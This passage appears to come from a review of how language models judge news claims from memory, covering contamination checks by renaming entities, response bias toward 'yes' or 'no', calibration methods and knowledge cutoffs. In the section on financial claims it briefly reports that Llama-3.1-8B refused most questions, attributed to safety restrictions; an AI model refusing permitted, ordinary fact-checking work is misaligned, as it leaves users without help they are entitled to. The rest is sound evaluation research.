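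Llama-3.1-8B does almost as well in this table, but its caution is useful only if it judges claims correctly once the evidence arrives. With the latest headlines, it was right half the time, compared with 72% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, gave firm verdicts before the event on most of the claims it should have left open, and did so again in December, when it scored 23%.

### Changing the names

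A model might do well because its training data included the test claims. To check for this, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-235B replace the people, organisations and places in every claim, background note and headline with invented names, so "Trump" might become "Wannetta". With the latest headlines, this renaming lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 77% to 71% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 50% to 49%. A model that relied on remembered answers should lose more accuracy than these models did.

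To test whether comparing scores on original and renamed claims can reveal contamination, researchers deliberately trained three models on the test claims and their correct labels. Qwen3-30B then scored 99.9% on the original claims and 85% on the renamed ones, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 96% and 83%. These drops of about 14 points are much larger than those before the training, so the comparison can detect heavy contamination.

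The renaming test would probably miss milder cases of contamination. On the renamed claims, the contaminated Llama still scored 34 points higher than the original Llama had. Changing the names leaves the numbers, the events and most of the wording in place, and a model can memorize those too. The extra training may also have taught it how this benchmark phrases its fake claims. So a small drop after renaming doesn't prove that a score is free of contamination.

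Xu and colleagues combine the drop in score with the share of verdicts that changed, but one of their published shares can't be right. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that changed. They report that renaming changed 1.5% of the original Qwen3-30B's verdicts, but its accuracy changed by more than 5 points in all six of their conditions.

### Verdicts from memory

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on short claims about politics and finance in five languages, without giving them any evidence. The claims come from Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write to misleading posts on the social network X. A note becomes public when raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. GPT-5.5 wrote the claims from 2025 notes and the posts they corrected. One false claim is that 55 million people live in the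 United States on US visas.

The models received each claim with its date and had to answer TRUE or FALSE. Of the 3,578 test claims, 63% are true. Singh and colleagues report macro F1, and the label counts give the two baselines in this table:

| Model or baseline | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 0.59 |
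| *Tossing a coin* | *0.49* |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.46 |
| *Always "TRUE"* | *0.39* |
| Ministral-8B | 0.37 |

Five of the seven models clearly beat both baselines. The other two scored below the coin-flip baseline, but this may reflect a bias toward one answer, which sharply lowers macro F1, rather than a lack of knowledge about the news. The ranking doesn't closely follow model size. Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B scored higher than a EuroLLM model almost three times as large.

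Letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably help. It lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 0.63 to 0.59 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.66 to 0.61, but raised the closed model Grok-4.3's from 0.54 to 0.72. Reasoning adds no new facts, so any gain must come from better use of information the model already has.

Label errors probably lower these scores, and the wording of the claims may raise them. When human reviewers checked 361 claims for themselves, they agreed with 90% of the labels, so even a perfect fact-checker would score only about 0.90, and a score of 0.70 is about 0.20 below that practical ceiling. False claims come from the posts, while true ones come mostly from the notes that corrected them. GPT-5.5 was told to write both kinds at the same level of detail, but corrections may still sound different from rumours, and a model could use that difference without knowing the facts.

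Models are less accurate on claims that professional fact-checkers have checked. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several models without search tools on 500 claims from *AVeriTeC*, which has four labels. Qwen3-8B scored 48%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a successor to the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 59%.

Both models beat the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, but they may be no more accurate than always answering "Refuted". That label applies to 57% of the claims in the training portion of *AVeriTeC*. If the 500 test claims have a similar mix, always answering "Refuted" would score about 57%, level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and well above Qwen3-8B. The models' macro F1 scores, 0.40 and 0.35, are still about twice the 0.18 for that constant answer, so their verdicts do depend on the claims.

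Two of the four labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", are also nearly impossible to get right from memory. They describe what human annotators found when they searched the web, and a model without a search tool can't repeat that search. A second set, made up of claims that involve numbers, has only the labels True, False and Conflicting. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49% on this set and Qwen3-8B scored 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The closed model GPT-5.4 scored 53% on *AVeriTeC* and 44% on the numerical claims, so the difficulty isn't specific to open-weight models.

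### Political statements without the speaker's name

*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and five open-weight models on 8,243 statements from LIAR: Qwen-3 14B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma-3 12B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.2 3B. The models had to reply TRUE or FALSE. The researchers counted 4,805 of the statements as true, so always answering TRUE would be correct 58.3% of the time.

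It is unknown whether any of the models beat that, because the study reports no accuracy figures, either overall or for true and false statements separately. The study was about gender bias and measured how often changing the speaker's job title, for example from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman", changed a model's verdict.

Each statement appeared in three versions, with a neutral, a male and a female job title, and the label was the same for all three. If a model's verdicts on the three versions differ, at least one is wrong, which sets a lower limit on its error rate. Llama-3.2 3B gave differing verdicts on 35% of the statements, so at least 12% of its verdicts were errors. For Qwen-3 14B, the most consistent model, the figures are 10% and 3%. The true error rates could be far higher, because a model can give the same wrong verdict on all three versions.

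Switching between male and female titles changed 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts, depending on the model. Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to gender alone, but their method doesn't support that conclusion. They used each model's default settings, which normally involve choosing words partly at random. A model that gives its preferred answer 87% of the time will change its verdict between two identical prompts in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 23% of cases. Without figures for repeated runs of the same prompt, we can't tell how many of the changes were due to chance.

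The evidence for a consistent direction is stronger, since random changes should cancel out. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B each labeled about 2 percentage points more of the statements false when the speaker was a man. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 labeled very slightly fewer of them false.

This version of LIAR would be a poor measure of factual knowledge even if accuracy figures were available, because the models were given the speaker's job title but not the name. For example, one statement from an unnamed "U.S. Representative" is "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled." Even a well-informed model couldn't check that without knowing who said it.

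Chalehchaleh and colleagues probably counted LIAR's "half true" statements as true, since 58% of their statements are labeled true, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted claims that mix truth and falsehood as false. If so, the same verdict on the same statement could be marked right in one study and wrong in the other.

### Well-known facts are much easier

Language models can answer true-or-false questions about better-known facts, so poor scores on news claims don't mean that they can't handle this kind of question. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested models on KaBLE, a set of questions about facts, knowledge and beliefs that they first presented in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). In its simplest task, a model has to say whether a statement is true. Newer models averaged about 91% on both true and false statements. Older models averaged 84.8% on true statements and 71.5% on false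 ones.

These averages mix open-weight and closed models, so they don't show how accurate any one open-weight model is. The older models accepted 28.5% of the false statements but rejected only 15.2% of the true ones, so they leaned towards answering "true". The newer models had no such lean on average, and they separated true from false much better. If we treat the averages as coming from a single model and assume equal spread for true and false statements, d′, a measure of that separation, rises from about 1.6 to 2.7.

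A model that can do this understands the question and can produce a readable answer. If it still does badly on news, the more likely causes are that it doesn't know about the event, the claim is vague, or the label is debatable.

The wording of the question matters even for familiar facts. In other KaBLE tasks, the user states a belief, and the model has to say whether the user holds it. Models often fail to confirm this when the belief is false. They seem to judge the claim instead of answering the question about the user. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) extends this work to 18 verbs of belief and to instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. A test of news claims avoids this problem if it asks directly whether the claim is true, rather than whether a speaker is right to believe it.

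### Most of these models are old

The Llama 3 models in *LiveFact* and *Unequal Verdicts* date from 2024, but researchers still use them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026) tests Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (November 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B on scientific claims.

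Small models are cheap to run, and using the same ones makes it easier to compare results between studies. But their scores are a bad guide to what open-weight models can do at the end of 2026. Even in *LiveFact*, which only includes models released by the end of 2025, Llama-3.1-8B scores 32 points below the best open-weight model.

Researchers do not seem to have published scores on news claims for open-weight models released in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is probably the newest model with a score here. It scored 59% on *AVeriTeC* from memory alone, so its result can't be compared with the 82% that Qwen3-235B achieved with headlines. Newer models could be tested on the *LiveFact* claims about events of January 2026, which Xu and colleagues have also released.

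## Models that give the same answer to almost everything

Llama-3.1-70B scored 24.0% on ClimateFEVER, a set of real-world climate claims with four possible labels, about the same as random guessing (24.2%). The model had no evidence to read, but lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the low score, because the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.0% on the same claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* also reports macro F1, which was 0.17 for the larger model and 0.22 for random guessing. A lower macro F1 at about the same accuracy suggests that the model gave some labels far too often. It probably didn't favour "Supports", because that is the most common label and favouring it would have raised the model's score.

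On *AVeriTeC*, also without evidence, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller one 31%. "Refuted" is the right answer for 61% of the 500 *AVeriTeC* claims that *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes, so a model that favoured that answer would lose little accuracy there but could score very poorly on ClimateFEVER. The larger model's answers did depend on the *AVeriTeC* claims, though, since its macro F1 of 0.43 is more than twice what it would get by always giving the same answer.

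Researchers call a tendency to prefer one label, whatever the claim says, response bias.

### How a preferred word shifts every verdict

Behind each token's probability is a score, and the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores. In a simplified picture, that difference has two parts:

log [P("True") / P("False")] = e + w

The model answers "True" whenever e + w is above zero, where e is how strongly the claim's content supports the answer "True" and w is a preference for the word "True" that is the same for every claim. If w is large enough, the sum is above zero for every claim, and the model answers "True" to everything even though e still differs between true and false claims.

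Suppose a model with no preference (w = 0) would judge 69% of true claims and 69% of false claims correctly. If e follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of claim, a growing preference for "True" has this effect:

| Size of w, in standard deviations of e | True claims right | False claims right | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 93% | 31% | 62% |
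| 2 | 99% | 7% | 53% |

The first step raises accuracy on true claims by 24 points and lowers it on false claims by 38. Accuracy on a balanced set falls by only 7 points, because the gain offsets most of the loss. After the second step the model scores 53%, close to chance, though it has the same information about the claims as before.

A model can favour one answer word regardless of the claim. Hasan and colleagues summarise 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found three such biases. Models favour words that are common in their training text. When the prompt contains solved examples, they also favour the label that most of the examples carry, and the label of the last one. Some bias of this kind may also explain the behaviour of the base models that answered "Real" to nearly every *LiveFact* claim.

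A preference of a given size matters most when e is close to zero, meaning the model knows little about the claim. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with general-knowledge, reading and medical questions. They sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong, or didn't know, then asked each question in two formats. One required "Yes" or "No", and the other offered a choice between two full statements. To calculate their bias score, they subtracted accuracy on "Yes" questions from accuracy on "No" questions in each format, then halved the difference between the two results.

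On questions a model couldn't answer, the score showed an extra lean towards "No" in 24 of 28 model-dataset combinations. The lean was weaker where the model had an answer, right or wrong. It didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen2.5-7B leaned clearly, Mistral-7B only a little, and GPT-4o more than Mistral-7B.

### What a single "yes" mixes together

A model may answer "yes" to "Is this claim true?" because it judges the claim true, because it tends to answer "yes", because it tends to choose whichever option the prompt lists first, or because of how the question is worded. A plain yes/no test can't distinguish these causes.

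*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them with 1.35 million trials on ten closed models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The trials used 20 moral dilemmas, not news, and asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action. Because moral dilemmas have no answer key, the study measured how far answers moved, not how often they were wrong.

The basic tool is a pair of questions that reverse the meaning of "yes". For news, the pair could be "Is this claim true?" and "Is this claim false?" Let p₊ be how often the model treats the claim as true when "yes" means true, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" means true. Then:

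lean towards the claim: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the word "yes": b = p₊ − p₋

Both z and b range from −1 to 1. If a model says "yes" to the first question in 30% of trials and "no" to the second in 80%, it seems to disbelieve the claim judging by the first question alone. Both questions together give z = 0.10, a slight lean towards believing the claim, and b = −0.50, a strong tendency to answer "no".

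If the prompt always prints "yes" before "no", b mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its position. Huang therefore ran every pair in both orders. The average of the two b values is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a b of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the largest in the study. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position, so the model was biased toward "no" and also toward whichever word came last. By the same arithmetic, b would be −0.49 with "no" first.

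Neutral labels such as A and B also reveal what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, whether that is approval or opposition. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had a b of only −0.08, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42 with neutral labels and stayed positive with every other set of labels Huang tried. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no verdict attachment (+0.04). A test that only reverses the question would therefore rank Luna among the least biased models and Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased, although both have large biases of different kinds.

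All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such pull. The many trials make the estimates for these dilemmas very stable, but the main comparisons use only 18 dilemmas, and Huang's error margins reflect that smaller number. Luna and Sonnet 4.5 might not lean the same way on news. With an open-weight model, a researcher could run the same crossed design on news claims with little compute, by reading the answer probabilities instead of repeating each question many times.

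Hasan and colleagues asked some of their logic questions in two negative forms, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning. They point out that "Is it not...?" can sound in English as if the speaker expects a yes, so a model that has learned ordinary conversation may answer yes.

### Do models prefer to say "no"?

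People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. One estimate puts this tendency, called acquiescence bias, at about 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it in four open-weight models and GPT-4o, using questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for example, "What kind of clause is this?" and offered the answers "Valid" and "Void". Another version asked "Is this clause valid?" and required "Yes" or "No".

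In English, all five models chose the second option more often once it was called "No":

| Model | Second option, neutral question | "No", yes/no question | Change | Share of "No" over "agree" and "disagree" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | +203% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | +190% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | +144% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | +70% | 51% |
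| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | +31% | 35% |

Each count is out of 3,394 questions. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The main evidence that the bias holds regardless of meaning comes from a version that asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means agreement. In that version too, four of the five models said "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral version.

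That comparison uses the wrong baseline. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times. A bias toward the word "no" should have raised that count above 2,915.

The last column of the table applies the logic of Huang's pairs to Braun's counts. A model that judged each text consistently and had no preference for either word would answer "no" to exactly half of the "agree" and "disagree" questions combined. GPT-4o comes close. The four open-weight models answered "no" less than half the time, so they favoured "yes" across the two questions. In all five models, however, every yes/no version made the model less likely to accept the first option, whether accepting it meant answering "yes" or "no". Braun's counts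 are therefore better evidence of a bias against endorsing statements than of a bias towards the word "no".

In one German example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 721 times and "yes" 34 times when asked whether clauses were valid. When asked whether it disagreed that they were valid, it answered "yes" 642 times and "no" 113 times. It treated most clauses as void in both cases, so it was not just repeating one word. When the question was worded neutrally, it had called most of them valid. Across models, German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

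Other work also finds more negative answers when models must choose between two words. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that binary questions produced more opposition to value statements, more negative readings of a text's sentiment, and more "No" answers than continuous scales did. Control experiments suggested that differences in wording and in how labels were assigned don't fully explain this. Song and colleagues found that offering "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options, so that the model doesn't have to produce the word, reduced the lean toward negative answers in most cases for every model except Mistral-7B.

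Whether a push towards "no" improves accuracy depends on which errors a model already makes. In one of Braun's tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly accepted only 2% of the items under the neutral question, so the push could do little except lower its accuracy. In another task, Mistral-Small-24B wrongly accepted 48% of the items, and the same push improved its accuracy.

### True news that models reject

A model that leans towards answering "false" rejects true news reports. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models whether financial claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. All the models had an F1 above 0.85 for false claims and a much lower F1 for true ones. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models did best on the true claims, followed by Qwen models and then Mistral models. Liu and colleagues conclude that models detect false statements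 reliably but answer conservatively when a statement is true.

The label counts weaken both conclusions. Only 23 of the 144 claims are true. A program that always answered "false" would have a precision of 121/144 and a recall of 100% for false claims:

F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 1 / (0.84 + 1) ≈ 0.91

An F1 above 0.85 therefore doesn't prove that a model can recognise false claims. A gap between its F1 scores for the two labels doesn't prove that it favours one answer, either. A model that judged exactly 85% of each kind of claim correctly would have an F1 of about 0.90 for false claims and 0.64 for true ones, because it would wrongly accept 18 false claims, nearly as many as the 20 true claims it correctly accepted.

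The ranking doesn't show a simple effect of size. Liu and colleagues say that larger or more advanced models recognise true statements better, but the Mistral group at the bottom includes Mixtral 8x22B, which is several times larger than the Qwen3 models tested. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, is missing from the ranking because it refused to answer most of the questions, which the researchers put down to safety restrictions.

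The stronger evidence comes from changing the prompt while keeping the claims the same. When the prompt gave the model the role of a small private investor, or of someone who follows the crowd, scores on true claims usually fell. The labels hadn't changed, so the mix of labels can't explain the drop. The roles made the models more inclined to judge claims false, even though they had no bearing on the facts.

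How often a model calls genuine news fake can also depend on the subject. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on full articles from GossipCop, a collection of real and fake stories, mostly celebrity news. The table gives the share of genuine articles that each model called fake.

| Model | Genuine entertainment news called fake | Genuine hard news called fake |
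|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are far larger than chance would produce. Writing style doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news, DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of them fake both before and after the rewrite, and the number GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 11 to 16. The reasons the models gave for a sample of their errors were often that private life is impossible to verify or that entertainment journalism is inherently unreliable.

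Overall, though, DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned towards answering "real". It recognised more than 82% of the genuine entertainment articles but only 51% of the 347 fake ones. The 1% error rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also need to be checked against results on fake articles, because a program that called every article real would have an error rate of zero in this table. Lai measured performance on fake articles only for DeepSeek-V3.2.

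People err on the side of doubt too. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. The experiments didn't give people and models the same test, so these figures can't show which are more sceptical.

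People's scepticism also varies with content. Pfänder and Altay found that participants were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics (by 0.78 standard deviations), but found no evidence that politics changed how well they told true news from false. The threshold for believing a report can therefore differ between kinds of news in both people and models, and a single figure for response bias would average over these differences.

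### Models that accept too much

Some models lean the other way and label most items factual. *CAAFC* reports that GPT-4, which is not open-weight, had a recall of 0.91 for factual items and 0.18 for non-factual ones, with an accuracy of 0.54. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested it for comparison with CAAFC, their automated fact-checker built on the open-weight Gemma 3 27B. The test used 245 dialogues from DiaHalu rather than news claims, and the task was to judge whether each conversation contained factual errors.

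| System | Factual dialogues right | Dialogues with errors right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 18% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 92% | 70% |
| CAAFC | 47% | 94% | 70% |

GPT-4 accepted almost all of the dialogues, while GPT-5.2, given the same prompt and dialogues, rejected more than half of the factual ones. Only the model changed, so the test material alone can't explain whether a model leans toward accepting or rejecting.

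GPT-5.2 also distinguished the two kinds of dialogue better. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, GPT-4 would score about 58% and GPT-5.2 about 75% with a threshold that favored neither answer. Removing the bias would therefore have raised each model's score by only 4 or 5 points, so most of the gap between them reflects a real difference in ability.

*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) reports an open-weight example from a related task, deciding whether a statement is worth fact-checking at all. In one collection, where 26.5% of the statements were worth checking, Gemma 3 4B classified 65.7% as worth checking and the smaller Gemma 3 1B classified 53.0% that way. The larger model caught more of the statements worth checking (90% against 78%) but also wrongly flagged more of the others (57% against 44%). Their balanced accuracies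 differ by less than a percentage point, so on this collection the larger model was more inclined to flag statements but about equally good at distinguishing those worth checking from the rest.

### Correcting the lean

The method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, contextual calibration, estimates the model's preference from a prompt without content. The researcher puts something meaningless, such as "N/A", where the claim would be. Any preference for "True" that remains can't come from a claim, so the researcher divides it out:

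corrected odds = odds of "True" for the claim / odds of "True" for the empty prompt

In the Marseille example, the model assigned 0.46 to "True" and 0.31 to "False", odds of about 1.5 in favour of "True". Suppose it assigns three times as much probability to "True" as to "False" when the claim is just "N/A". The corrected odds are 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, or a probability of about 0.33 for "True", so the verdict changes to False, which is correct. The method estimates w in the earlier formula and subtracts it.

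According to Hasan and colleagues, correcting for the preference a model shows when given "N/A" in place of a claim brought large gains in accuracy on the models of the time. The method's weakness is that it assumes the model has the same preference when it judges a real claim. Later researchers replaced "N/A" with words from the subject area, or used the average prediction over a batch of test items. If nine news claims in ten are false, a model that mostly answers "False" may be right, and a batch correction that pulls its answers towards an even split would make it less accurate. All versions require the model's probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

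A researcher with some labelled claims can set the threshold directly. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) had the closed model GPT-5.4 mini rate how misleading 2,159 claims checked by PolitiFact were. False claims averaged 0.914 and true ones 0.727, so a threshold of 0.5 would have labelled the average true claim false. With a threshold of 0.86, the model identified 92% of the false or mostly false claims and 52% of the true or mostly true ones.

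Those results amount to an accuracy of about 89%, while always answering "false" would have scored 91% on the same claims. The researchers also appear to have chosen the cut-off using the ratings of the same claims they report results on. Even a cut-off chosen on held-out claims wouldn't solve the problem Lai found, because one cut-off can't suit both entertainment and hard news if the model rates them by different standards.

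Changing the prompt is easier but less reliable. Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. The model then accepted 77 of the 155 genuine articles it had twice called fake, and it recognised fake articles about as well as before. Some of the 77 might have changed anyway, because 38% of the model's original errors had disappeared when Lai repeated the first prompt. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 errors and created 7 new ones.

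Adding an option such as "I don't know" can reduce unfounded "No" answers, but it can also reduce well-founded ones. When Song and colleagues offered Qwen2.5-7B this option in the yes/no format, the model no longer gave about 60% of its correct "No" answers to questions it had earlier shown it could answer. In most cases, models leaned further towards "No" when they reasoned step by step before answering.

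Researchers can swap the labels to correct for a model's preference for one word or position. They ask each question with "yes" first, with "no" first, and in a version where "yes" means false, then average the results. This multiplies the number of runs and doesn't correct for a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, as the results for GPT-5.6-Luna show. Huang also tried removing the answer format altogether, so that the tested model stated its decision in free text and a second model classified it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the texts that both had scored, and the decisions largely matched the tested models' ratings on graded scales (median correlation 0.87).

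Researchers can also pair each claim with its negation, such as "A dockers' strike did not close the port of Marseille for nine days in March", and give credit only if the model judges both correctly. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero, while random guessing scores 25% on average. Hasan and colleagues similarly ask each question in an affirmative and a negated form in their logic test, but they score it by the lower of the two class accuracies.

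The negated Marseille sentence is true if the strike lasted four days or if there was no strike, but a reader may take it to imply that there was one. Language models have also mishandled negation in earlier work cited by Hasan and colleagues, so a low score on pairs may reflect trouble with the word "not" more than a bias or a gap in knowledge.

Scoring claims in pairs also fails to detect a bias about whether events happened, like that of the German Llama. A model that doubts every reported event would reject "The strike closed the port" and accept "The strike did not close the port". On a balanced set, it would get full credit for every pair built on a false claim and none for any pair built on a true one. Its overall score would be 50%, twice the score expected from random guessing. Only separate scores for the two groups, 100% and 0%, would reveal that it had given every event the same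 verdict.

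## Claims about events the model never learned of

Correcting a model's preference for one answer helps only if the model has some information about the claim. It has none about an event after its knowledge cutoff, because its training data end before the first report. If it must still choose an answer, it can rely on how often such things happen, what it knows about the people and places named, and whether the wording resembles a hoax or a news agency's report.

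### Why plausibility is a poor substitute

In an invented example, two reports describe events after the model's training cutoff. The first, "Firefighters in Porto spent Thursday night getting a cow down from a cinema roof", is true. The second says that Latvia's parliament passed its budget by 57 votes to 41, and is false because someone changed the 53 in the original report to 57.

Suppose a model rates plausibility from 0 to 1 and gives the cow story 0.2. It gives the Latvian report 0.7 with either number, since nothing it has learned makes 53 votes more likely than 57. No threshold then classifies all three claims correctly. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the true cow story and accepts the altered vote. A threshold below 0.2 accepts the cow story but also the altered vote, and one above 0.7 rejects the altered vote but also both true reports. General knowledge would expose an altered vote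 only if the number were impossible, such as 75 votes to 41 in a parliament of 100 seats.

On a test that used only altered numbers, this model's sensitivity (d′) would be about zero. Surprising true stories can push it below zero, because the model ranks them below ordinary-sounding falsehoods.

Language models are also unreliable at judging what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that models give to sentences about possible and impossible events. When the possible event was unusual and the impossible one used words more closely related to the context, versions of the open-weight models Yi and SmolLM gave the possible sentence the higher probability in only 23% to 36% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The study didn't test verdicts on claims, but its results suggest that familiar combinations of words can affect a sentence's probability more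 than whether the event could happen.

For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked the closed model GPT-4o-mini what it relied on. They used 800 AI-written false claims about eight events after its cutoff, having dropped 12 other events that the model said it knew about. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and named its basis:

| Basis the model named | Claims |
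|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

The difficulty of post-cutoff claims seems to depend heavily on the topic. For only 17% of the claims about the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting, the model reported having no basis for a judgement, compared with 55% to 63% for the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge and two other topics. Older conspiracy theories surround the Forum, and general knowledge is enough to reject a claim that it implants microchips. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

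### How far accuracy falls

Several studies find a clear drop in accuracy on claims about events after a model's training data ended. *Global-Liar* (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 statements from after September 2021, when their training data ended. Its regression implies that the odds of a correct answer halved, which would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 54%. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports 70% for GPT-4o on claims from before 2024 and 49% on claims from 2025.

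The largest comparison that includes open-weight models is in Chinese. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,435 real and fake claims from Chinese rumour-debunking websites, split by each model's cutoff. Accuracy averaged 77% before the cutoff and 70% after it. Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 83% to 75%.

Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy didn't fall after its cutoff. It was 61% before and 63% after, probably because the model labeled nearly every claim real, so its accuracy depended little on knowing about the events. Guo and colleagues write that small models tend to call claims misinformation, but their figures by subject imply the reverse for this one. Of the 1,569 claims about culture, 323 were fake, and the model had an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.28. Both scores are possible only if it caught about 52 of the fake claims and accepted practically all the real ones.

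Other studies find no sharp change at the cutoff. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on PolitiFact claims, and Fontana and colleagues found a decline only for true claims. A model would show this one-sided decline if it answered "False" whenever it didn't recognise an event. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* suggests that the drop may also be small because a claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it.

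### Where a model's knowledge ends

Another reason for mixed results is that the published cutoff may be wrong. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) located cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as when an actor died. They told the models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

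Models' knowledge of events often declined in steps as the events became more recent. Gemma 3 27B averaged 1.11 on events up to February 2023, 0.88 from then until May 2024, and 0.13 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may correspond to successive stages of training. But more than a dozen models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, which points to a shared cause, such as similar web data or harder questions from that month on.

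The dates when scores fall also differ from the knowledge cutoffs that developers declare. OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's scores fell in September 2023. When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021.

The kind of fact matters too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 dated US facts, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions, as multiple-choice questions. To measure knowledge, they excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the halfway point between chance and its level for 2015 to 2020. For Llama-3.3-70B, the different methods give very different dates:

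| Source of the date | End of Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge |
|---|---|
| Meta's declared cutoff | December 2023 |
| The model's own answer | December 2023 |
| News questions (Pęzik and colleagues) | Drops in February and September 2023 |
| Economic and financial facts (Qian and colleagues) | Mid-2021 |

These dates don't necessarily contradict each other. Many texts cover a major news story, but few give a month-end share price, so a model may know the story but forget the price or never learn it. A test of news claims therefore needs a cutoff measured on news.

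Asking a model whether it knows a fact doesn't reliably identify events it never learned of. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts in Qian and colleagues' test, but its accuracy was 36%, compared with about 27% for guessing. GPT-5 erred in the other direction and correctly answered 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date nearly stopped it from claiming prior knowledge, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

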